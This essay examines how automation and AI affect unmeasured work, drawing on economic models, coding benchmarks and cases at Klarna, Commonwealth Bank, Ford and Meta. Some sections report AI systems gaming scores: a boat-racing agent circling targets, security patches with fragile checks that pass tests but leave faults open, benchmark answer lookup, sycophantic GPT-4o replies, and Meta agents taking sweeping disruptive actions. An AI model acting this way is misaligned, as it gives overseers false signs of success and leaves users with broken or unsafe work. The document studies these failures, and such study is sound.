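AT&T's replacement of telephone operators with mechanical switches, one of the largest automation projects of the last century, shows how much can depend on a narrow task. AT&T dominated American telephone service from the 1880s to the 1980s. At first, operators connected every call by hand, and by the 1920s they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, then the country's largest employer. An inventor produced a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 and replaced its last manual local service, on an island off California, in 1978.

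Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why automating telephone switching took nearly a century. Connecting a call looked like an ideal task for a machine. AT&T had the money and expertise, made its own equipment and had known since the 1900s that manual switching was reaching its limits. Large cities had billions of possible connections, and as the network grew, switchboards became a bottleneck and service got worse.

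Nearly everything else at AT&T had developed around the operators, including its services, prices, equipment, billing, accounting and dealings with customers. A machine that only connected calls would have left many of these arrangements without the operators they relied on. AT&T had to adapt both the business and the technology before automation could be profitable.

Feigenbaum and Gross contrast interdependent tasks, such as switching calls, with independent ones, such as washing clothes, where a machine can replace the labour and little else has to change. Serving in a restaurant is closer to switching calls, though it looks simple. A robot that carries food also has to take orders, clear tables and bring the bill, all in time with the kitchen and the diners, or the restaurant has to find other ways of doing those things.

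Interdependence explains only part of the delay. Even after AT&T had solved the organisational problems, mechanical switching was profitable mainly in large markets, and much of the population lived in areas with small exchanges. AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably didn't cause the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave the company reasons to invest in switching equipment.

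The AT&T case supports both sides of the argument about unmeasured work. An apparently simple task can support many others, as the critics of separation claim, but AT&T discovered this and adapted before it automated widely. Many of the connections that delayed AT&T's automation would have been hard to overlook, though, since a telephone company soon finds out if it can't send correct bills. A firm gets no such warning when it removes a source of friendly advice. AI software is also much cheaper to try than a new telephone exchange, so firms today have less reason to study a job carefully before they automate part of it.

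### What the remaining staff want to do

Machines can change how people feel about the tasks they keep. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm whose workers each find some tasks more burdensome than others. The firm can't see these preferences and has to avoid overloading anyone, so it offers a choice of workloads and lets workers exchange one kind of task for another.

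If workers' preferences are fairly easy to guess, automating one task makes it easier for the firm to get the others done, much as the separation argument predicts. If their preferences are hard to guess, automation can make one of the remaining tasks harder to get done, because the mix of tasks had helped the firm learn which tasks each worker minded. On the support desk, someone might have been willing to take the angriest callers in exchange for a quiet afternoon of password resets, but the firm can't offer that exchange once the resets are automated. The basic model holds wages fixed, so it suits the first months after a change better than the long run.

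Working next to a machine can also weaken people's effort. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a team whose members work on a project in sequence. Each can see whether the previous person made an effort, but the manager sees only the final result. An AI agent always works hard, even if the person before it has been lazy, so that person has one less reason to make an effort. The manager may do best to leave some of the AI's capacity unused.

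People also give extra time to tasks they enjoy. If staff enjoy caring for callers, they may spend freed time on it without being told to. But their employer may think they already spend too long on it. In the model in Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (2026), a firm that pays by the hour for a minimum amount of each task can't stop workers from doing more of the tasks they like, which gives it a reason to automate those tasks. In the same model, a salaried contract that prices the whole job removes this reason.

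### When passable work becomes cheap

AI can weaken a job even if the worker keeps every task. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes both careful and passable work easier, but passable work more so. A worker can take seconds to accept a draft that looks fine, but checking that it suits the customer still takes thought.

In their model, the firm sees whether the work succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. It can pay for success but can't fine the worker for failure. Suppose successful work is worth 10 to the firm. Careful work always succeeds, and passable work succeeds 60% of the time. The worker has no other job to go to. AI changes the costs of effort as follows.

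| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost of careful work | 3 | 2.5 |
| Worker's cost of passable work | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pay needed for careful work | 3 | 5 |
| Firm's profit from the careful job | 7 | 5 |
| Firm's profit from the low-effort job | 4 | 5.5 |
| Total value of careful work, after effort | 7 | 7.5 |

The pay for success, w, has to meet two conditions. It must cover the cost of careful work, or nobody will take the job. It must also make care more attractive than coasting, since a worker who coasts still collects w 60% of the time. Before AI, the second condition is

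w − 3 ≥ 0.6w − 2

so w must be at least 2.5. The worker needs 3 to take the job, so the firm pays 3 and keeps 7. After AI, the condition becomes

w − 2.5 ≥ 0.6w − 0.5

and w must be at least 5. The firm now keeps only 5, although careful work has become easier.

The firm can instead stop asking for care, pay a flat 0.5 and accept that four jobs in ten will fail. Its average profit is then 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. It switches, although careful work would create 7.5 in total, and ends up with less than the 7 it made before AI. It may be unable to go back, because workers can often use AI without permission, and Fahn and colleagues show that they may do so even when this leaves both them and the firm worse off.

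The result depends heavily on the assumption about effort. If AI instead cut the cost of careful work to 1.5 and of passable work to 0.5, the gap would stay at 1, and the firm could get careful work for 2.5 and earn 7.5, more than before. Fahn and colleagues support their assumption with experiments in writing and customer support, in which AI helped the weaker workers most. But these experiments compare different people, whereas the model compares two levels of effort by the same person. AI may help novices write like experts without making experts less careful.

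Better alternatives for workers can also preserve careful jobs. If the worker could get something worth 1 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay 1.5 for passable work and would earn only 4.5 from it. The firm would still earn 5 from the careful job, because the wage of 5 already gives the worker more than the alternative, so it would keep that job. Fahn and colleagues warn that the opposite can happen across a whole labour market. As careful jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer jobs, which worsens workers' alternatives and makes low-effort jobs still more attractive to firms.

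A related problem is that as an AI system improves, people need larger bonuses for correct answers to make checking its output worthwhile. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a worker can submit the AI's answer without any effort, and the final answer is wrong only if the AI made an error and the worker missed it. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and careful checking catches nine errors in ten. Checking then raises the chance of a correct answer by 18 percentage points. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking raises it by 1.8 points. A worker who values the effort of a check at $1 would need a bonus of about $5.60 for each correct answer in the first case and $56 in the second.

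Checking less is often sensible when errors are rare, but it becomes neglect when a remaining error is serious, such as a refusal of urgent help, and the worker has stopped reading closely. The model also depends on someone knowing which answers were right. If nobody records whether a caller was reassured, the firm can't pay workers for reassuring callers, and that care depends only on the worker's own standards.

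### When each side is right

The separation argument is strongest for tasks like password resets, which teach staff little and take up time and patience that callers need. It also holds only if the firm keeps enough staff and ties their pay only weakly to whatever it can still count. Ranking them by calls per hour would bring back the multitask problem.

The critics are right when people did the unmeasured work in the course of the measured task, as with the warnings to engineers, or when the firm takes the time saved as a sign that it has too many staff. They are also right when AI makes it easy to do a passable job and hard to tell who did a careful one, which can happen even if the firm automates only part of a task.

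Both can be right about the same desk. Keeping eight of the ten staff would give callers 320 hours a week instead of 200, and the engineers might still hear nothing. The models also assume that whoever decides on staffing knows what the unmeasured work is worth, which isn't the case in many real firms. If that person sees only ticket counts, cutting the desk to four looks like a pure saving, and the models give no reason to expect the firm to stop at five.

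## Do AI agents themselves neglect what is not scored?

A support desk that kept only four of its ten staff could still serve customers well if its AI agents did some of the uncounted work. An agent might notice that a customer is confused, or report an odd error to the engineers without being asked. The multitask model can't predict whether it will, because an AI agent doesn't tire or earn a wage. If an agent neglects customers, the cause must be its developer's training, the firm's instructions, or information the agent cannot see.

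Missing information is the simplest cause to fix. An agent that receives only a customer's latest message can't take into account that she asked the same question twice that week, however well it was trained. The firm can solve this by giving the agent her history.

A firm's performance measures also affect AI agents differently from people. A daily ranking on the office wall does not change how an agent behaves. The number of tickets closed influences an agent only if somebody uses it in training, mentions it in the agent's instructions or uses it to choose a product. A firm that tries five agents and keeps the one that closes the most tickets may have picked the one that closes them too soon.

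### What a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it does harm to pursue a score that omits some of what people value. Their model has a person who wants certain things and a robot, standing for any AI system, that can bring them about. It assumes the following:

- The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
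- The attributes draw on shared resources. Once those run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's score leaves out at least one attribute. The robot raises the score as far as it can and has no other connection to what the person wants.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the score, so its work would not yet have settled.

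Their example is a system that recommends videos and posts. The designer values ad revenue (A), good engagement (B), varied content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the total value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, which the model expresses as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The squares make each further unit of an attribute require more resources than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer scores the system on A and B alone. The numbers below are invented. In this example, no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being but little revenue.

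| A and B, each | C and D, each | Score (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the total value both rise, because the system starts with too little revenue. Then the score keeps rising while the total falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the score but uses up the remaining variety and well-being, which were worth 2.

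Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always a mistake, because the attribute may matter little or its minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. Roughly, if using more resources to improve an attribute brings diminishing returns, and an attribute the score omits can fall far enough, then pursuing any incomplete score eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start.

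The theorem applies to an AI agent on a support desk only if the unscored parts of its work compete with the scored parts, and for software they often don't. A kind sentence costs a fraction of a cent to generate. But finding out whether a customer's fault has also affected other people takes more computing, and a firm that limits the computing spent on each ticket creates that competition.

Developers don't train real agents forever either; they stop, test the result and change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises the score often enough can keep gaining from the robot, provided the robot gives up unscored things only where that raises the score. But the person has to be able to see what is happening to those unscored things, which managers can't do if they see only ticket counts.

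A score can also fail because of what it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that giving even a small reward for a step towards the goal can lead a system to stay at that step. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for solving a customer's problem and 1 point for each minute it spends asking questions. If it asks questions for five minutes, solves the problem and then waits twenty minutes for the next customer, it earns 15 points in 25 minutes, or 0.6 a minute. It earns more, 1 point a minute, if it keeps asking questions and never solves the problem.

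### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Leaving things out of a score is usually unavoidable. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the problem with writing contracts, which lawyers and economists have long known can't cover every situation. People can't foresee every situation, some things are impossible to describe or prove, and drafting takes time. The designer of an AI system faces the same limits when deciding what to reward.

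They illustrate the difference between people and machines with a job moving boxes across a room. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that appears in its path, but a person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. The person knows that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Much of what a good support worker does, including most tacit duties, is following implied terms like these.

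No simple rule can replace that knowledge. A designer could tell the robot to disturb as little as possible, but the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, and then speed would matter far more than the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a reliable AI system will have to consult human norms that are not part of its reward, as people do.

They also apply the multitask problem to machines. A developer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers in is hard. To get a car that lets them in, the developer might have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, much as a firm might weaken the reward for closing tickets.

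Firms now steer many AI agents with written prompts, and these are incomplete too. For example, "resolve refunds quickly and politely" fits both a patient explanation and a brisk apology. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models the prompt as a reward that can refer only to broad features of the output, though the designer cares about finer ones. In this model, no single prompt can produce certain outputs, but combining the work of several copies of an agent, each prompted differently, can produce some of them.

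The box-moving robot had no information about the value of a vase. Today's language models have probably learned most of the implied terms of ordinary work from human writing, including that they should not break other people's things. It remains uncertain how reliably they act on those terms when they are told only to move the boxes.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software is the best place to look for an answer because automatic tests score whether code works, and experienced programmers can then judge what the tests leave out.

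METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared test results with reviewers' judgements of AI-written code (METR, 2026). In its first such comparison, in 2025, it gave one AI model 18 programming tasks. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to use.

The 2026 comparison was larger and better controlled. METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

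Even after METR allowed for that strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which are faults the tests were supposed to catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

A firm comparing Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test results alone would have seen almost no difference, since each produced between 60 and 63 patches that passed the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality.

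These results show a gap between scored and unscored qualities, but both improved. Maintainers accepted more of the newer models' work than of the older models'. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference became small and statistically insignificant when METR counted only models that had been the best available on release.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have solved many of the problems with style and conventions. If so, part of the apparent neglect came from incomplete instructions.

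### Scoring the unstated requirements

A benchmark called FrontierCode now scores many of these qualities. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source developers (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Older benchmarks mainly check whether a change solves the problem and breaks nothing. FrontierCode also checks whether the change passes the project's formatting checks, includes tests that would have caught the original fault, leaves unrelated code alone, and is written so that other people can read and maintain it.

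One task is to write a function that prints warnings and make every warning in the program go through it. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model in the first results, consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The screen looks the same either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a long warning will go there. A test of what the program does today cannot detect this fault, and someone who has never heard of the AI agent may have to find it later.

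Scores on the two kinds of benchmark differed widely in mid-2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses automatic tests, and 29.3% on FrontierCode. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The gap partly reflects difficulty, because the benchmarks used different tasks and Opus 4.8's 13.4% was on FrontierCode's 50 hardest problems.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody states but a competent programmer would infer. If a request mentions a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Such an agent is like the support worker who fixes one customer's problem and then warns the engineers that others will have it too.

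Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on, and otherwise earns a share of the marks for quality. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met every essential requirement. The actual share is probably higher, so the score does not mean that maintainers would reject half of its work.

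Weaker models' scores fell much more between the previous version and FrontierCode 2.0. Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The newer tasks are larger as well as stricter about unstated requirements, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop reflects carelessness rather than lack of skill.

None of these benchmarks can show that scoring caused the neglect. To test that, researchers would need to compare the readability and thoroughness of code from two models that are identical except that one was trained heavily on automatic tests. The evidence so far fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's prediction that unscored qualities suffer, but it also fits the explanation that these qualities are harder to learn.

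### Passing the test without doing the job

An AI system can also raise its score without doing even the measured job properly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an early case at OpenAI in which a system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

Newer models do this more subtly. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two leading models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, six serious security faults to repair. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. A firm that judged repairs only by whether the tests passed would have counted such a patch as a success while remaining open to attack.

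Some of this may not be gaming, because a model that misunderstands a fault will produce the same kind of patch as one that has learned to aim at the test. The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, gave the models incorrect or incomplete information in some trials. Both models now have stronger successors.

Looking up the answer is a clearer case. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that lets models use the internet but gives zero to any attempt flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. Answers can also leak into training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites this leakage and flawed tests as reasons for abandoning what had been the standard benchmark for AI programming.

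OpenAI points out that tests can also reject different but equally good solutions, because programmers often write a test to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem in its own sample and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. In that sample, at least, tests were much more likely to pass poor work than to reject good work.

### Courtesy that nobody ordered

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no connection to human values except its score. Language models also learn from human writing, and their developers train them further on judgements of whole answers, which tend to favour tact and caution as well as accuracy. A firm that counts only closed tickets still gets a polite agent, because the developer's training rewarded something like politeness.

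The best comparisons of AI with professionals come from medicine. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public internet forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals then rated the answers without knowing whether a doctor or ChatGPT had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of ratings. They rated 79% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good in quality, compared with 22% of the doctors'. They also rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

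The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words against ChatGPT's 211. Their low scores may reflect a lack of spare time more than the way doctors practise medicine. Still, raters found the AI more empathetic in 13 of the 15 comparisons between chatbots and health professionals that Alastair Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that readers judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line responders, and preferred the AI replies even when they knew the source.

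People seem to value the same words more when they think a person wrote them. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave participants replies written by AI and told some that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive. A firm that replaces its staff with software that writes equally kind replies may therefore give customers something they value less, even if raters who don't know who wrote the replies see no difference.

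A high rating for empathy can be misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People had rewarded replies that pleased them, but such replies may be the opposite of what a worried or mistaken person needs.

Most empathy studies ask raters to judge the wording of a written reply, and many of the raters are not the people who needed help. The raters can't see whether anyone followed up the next day or spotted a problem the person asking hadn't mentioned, though care depends heavily on such things.

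The widow who wants to close her husband's account might well receive a warmer message from an AI agent than from a tired worker. She may also need somebody to notice that the electricity bill is paid from that account and that next month's payment will bounce. Raters who saw only the message would have no reason to mark it down for not mentioning the bill.

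## What have companies found after automating customer service and quality checks?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines how a whole support operation changes when AI becomes part of it, which ratings of single replies can't show. The study followed 5,172 people who answered customers' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The AI replaced none of them but suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore, so the study is evidence about assisting staff rather than automating their work.

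### AI suggestions on a real support desk

The tool was a version of OpenAI's GPT that its maker had trained further on the company's past chats, including those of its best staff. The maker also trained it to favour empathetic replies, so its training partly addressed the unscored part of the job.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people could train staff to use it, and the budget covered a limited number of licences, so members of the same team got it at different times. The researchers could therefore use records of 3 million chats to compare how workers' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed among colleagues who did not have it. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a pilot with 22 workers picked at random gave similar results.

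On average, staff did not use the AI to hurry customers along, although the multitask model would predict that they might under their bonus scheme. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay, and these usually depended on chats per hour and the share of problems solved.

| Measure | Before the AI | Change with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +15% |
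| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | No meaningful change |
| Tone of customers' messages, from −1 to 1 | 0.14 | +0.18 |
| Share of chats where the customer asked for a manager | About 6% | Down by almost a quarter |

The last two rows are the most useful here because bonuses did not usually depend on those measures. Customers on this desk sometimes swore at staff or typed in capitals, but their messages became noticeably friendlier. Among staff with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25% to about 15%. That result is less certain because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

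Customers may have been friendlier just because they got answers sooner, and their satisfaction scores didn't rise, so their friendliness doesn't prove that they received more care.

The averages also don't show how results differed by skill. The least skilled fifth of staff solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth worked no faster, and their customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved fell slightly. Yet the best staff increasingly followed the AI's suggestions over the months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The second explanation fits Fahn and colleagues' prediction about passable work.

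This loss could grow, because the tool learns from the best workers' chats. If those workers stop devising their own solutions, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from. The researchers looked for a decline over the period they studied and found none.

Outages of the AI tool provided evidence against the fear that staff who rely on AI stop learning. The tool occasionally failed for minutes or hours. During these failures, staff who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. The estimates are imprecise and cover only speed, but they suggest that people can learn from a machine's advice. New workers can't learn this way from chats that software handles alone.

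The study did not measure warnings to engineers or help for colleagues, so staff on this desk could have ended up doing more or less of this tacit work. The effect also depends on how the company later used the time saved. The study's rough estimate is that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. Managers also told the researchers that companies commonly raise targets when too many staff meet them, in which case staff would spend the saved time on more chats.

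Newer research has similar findings. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, cites work by Zhang and Narayandas in which AI suggestions made online chats faster and improved customers' mood. The effects varied with what the customer wanted and whether they had dealt with a chatbot before. In this research too, a person stayed in the conversation. Several companies have gone further and let AI deal with customers directly, or relied on it for checks that experienced staff used to make.

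### Klarna's good figures and lower quality

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The assistant had 2.3 million chats in its first month and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce had meanwhile shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, because the company did not replace people who left.

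In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a scheme in which people do customer service work remotely and log in when they choose. Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

Klarna had never relied on AI alone for customer service, although later retellings often claimed that it replaced its support staff with AI, regretted it and hired them back. Information Age, for example, writes that Klarna rehired some of its human staff after replacing them with chatbots. But heise online's *After AI offensive* points out that several thousand people still worked in Klarna's customer service. Klarna outsourced that work and hoped the new remote staff would eventually replace the outsourced workers, according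 to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first", and ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski later said the change did not mean mass rehiring.

Klarna had measured the number of chats, their speed and their cost. These figures still looked good in 2025. CX Dive reported that the assistant was handling two-thirds of inquiries, response times had improved by 82%, and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. If quality fell anyway, these figures did not capture the decline, which makes Klarna the company case that best fits the claim.

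Klarna's experience is also weak evidence. The claim that quality fell rests on one executive's judgement, and "lower quality" could mean cold replies, wrong answers to difficult questions or trouble reaching a person. Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year, and Siemiatkowski's remedy was to invest in human support, so cost-cutting may have harmed its human service while the AI's replies were adequate.

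### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, put a voice bot on its enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank justified separating tasks this way by saying it would leave staff free for matters "that need empathy and experience". ITPro reports that in July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

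Staff told their union that this was untrue. Calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers had not accounted for calls continuing to rise over several months.

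Both sides could have been right about the calls. The bot may have handled 2,000 a week that would otherwise have reached staff, while the total grew for other reasons. Even so, the bank's figure looks too small to justify the cuts. If the 45 people each worked 38 hours a week, those 2,000 calls would have needed about 50 minutes of staff time each to account for all their hours. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, but it would have had to save a great deal of time on them to make up the difference.

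The bank lost some of its capacity to answer calls, which any call centre can measure. It misjudged a number it already had, so this is not a case of unmeasured work disappearing unnoticed. The mistake may still have harmed unmeasured work, since a team leader who is answering calls has less time to help a new colleague, but no figures show whether that happened.

The people who noticed this mistake had a union and a tribunal to turn to, so it was harder to overlook than it would be at most companies. The bank had also made a woman redundant after 25 years' service, the last few of which she had spent teaching its chatbot how to respond to customers. AAP reported that the chairman said of her case at the bank's annual meeting, "We made a mistake".

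### Ford's 350 engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. Ford responded by bringing in 350 veteran engineers, according to *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain.

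Reports differ on where these engineers came from. Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, wrote that Ford had to rehire them because AI couldn't match their experience. On 2 July he added a statement in which Ford said it had found more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Bloomberg reported that Ford hired them over three years, and that many were former employees while others came from suppliers. Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300, and the rest may have been promoted from within.

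Ford probably brought back, hired or promoted about 350 people over three years, as Brogang reported, rather than dismissing 350 engineers and rehiring them all at once when it discovered its mistake. It is unclear how many of them had worked there before.

It is also uncertain whether AI had pushed out any of the experienced engineers. CBT News reports that Poon said Ford let them go before it could use their knowledge to train the AI. He is quoted as saying, more mildly, that Ford "didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to their experience.

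Ford's loss appeared in costs that every carmaker tracks. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). In 2025 Ford issued more recalls than any carmaker ever had in a year.

However, Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, calls recalls a lagging indicator, because cars designed years ago are still on the road. Recalls therefore partly reflect the work of earlier engineers. Changes in quality show up sooner in a survey by the research firm J.D. Power, which covers the first three months of ownership. Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in that survey in 2025 to first in 2026, while it was still the most recalled carmaker in America.

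Ford's AI failed at a measured task, helping to prevent defects. It seems to have failed because it lacked the unmeasured knowledge of how parts go wrong that engineers pick up over several generations of cars. An engineer who remembers a similar part breaking may worry about a design even if it meets every written requirement.

The veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger staff and correct the AI tools. Ford says they are free from daily production schedules. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put hard-to-measure work in a separate job.

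Nobody can say how much of the recovery is due to them, because Ford made other changes too. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader, and over the past few years it has replaced about two-thirds of the senior managers in that part of the business. It also involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Its biggest improvement in the J.D. Power survey was in infotainment, which Ford attributes to better software. Ford also blames the original trouble on several things, including the pandemic and remote working. Galhotra adds that teams had worked in isolation and caught defects late.

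Ford also still uses automated checks. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants use AI to inspect things like hoses and electrical connections, and they alert an operator when something looks wrong. The results are easy to check, since a hose is either attached or it isn't. Ford ran into trouble when it expected AI to anticipate faults that nobody had described to it.

### More code at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to hand much of its employees' daily work to AI agents in 2026. Under the plan, called Project OT, Meta considered cutting some teams by as much as 60%, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*, which summarises a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and more than 20 interviews. Meta confirmed the figure but said it applied to scenarios for certain teams, and that it had never assumed it would carry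 out every scenario.

NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May, a tenth of its workforce. Hours before the cuts, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called off planning for a second round that would have taken place in November. The Next Web attributes his decision to disappointing technology, but Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind.

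Meta's internal figures, which it declined to discuss, compare 2026 with the year before:

| Measure | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

Much of the code that Meta's agents wrote never reached users as a feature, though some of it may not have been intended to. If Meta had judged the agents by the amount of code they wrote, they would still have looked very successful.

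The incident figures are harder to interpret. The number of incidents rose about as fast as the number of features, so Meta may have had more failures mainly because it was changing more things. The time spent on incidents rose faster, which suggests that the average incident took about a fifth longer to fix.

An internal post from April warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", which is a better reason to suspect carelessness. Engineers know, without being told, not to make sweeping changes to a system that other teams depend on. The box-moving robot described by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield lacked this kind of implied term. The infrastructure teams had reported warning signs in March, so the job cuts in May can't have caused the first problems.

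The people who stayed had reasons to care less about their work. Meta had reassigned engineers to write puzzles for training AI, and many of them found the work rote. It had also recorded American employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents. In a half-yearly survey, the share of staff with a favourable view fell from 74% to 55%. After a drop this large, staff might volunteer less help and fewer warnings. The survey didn't measure whether they did, and fear of dismissal may have affected their answers more than AI did.

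### When a company reports no loss

According to The Decoder, Meta says the language models it uses to enforce its content rules made 13% fewer errors than human moderators in tests and caught 10% more violations. Moderation takes a lot of judgment, since the same sentence can be abuse in one post and satire in another. If Meta's figures are right, AI has improved work that people once thought too subtle for it.

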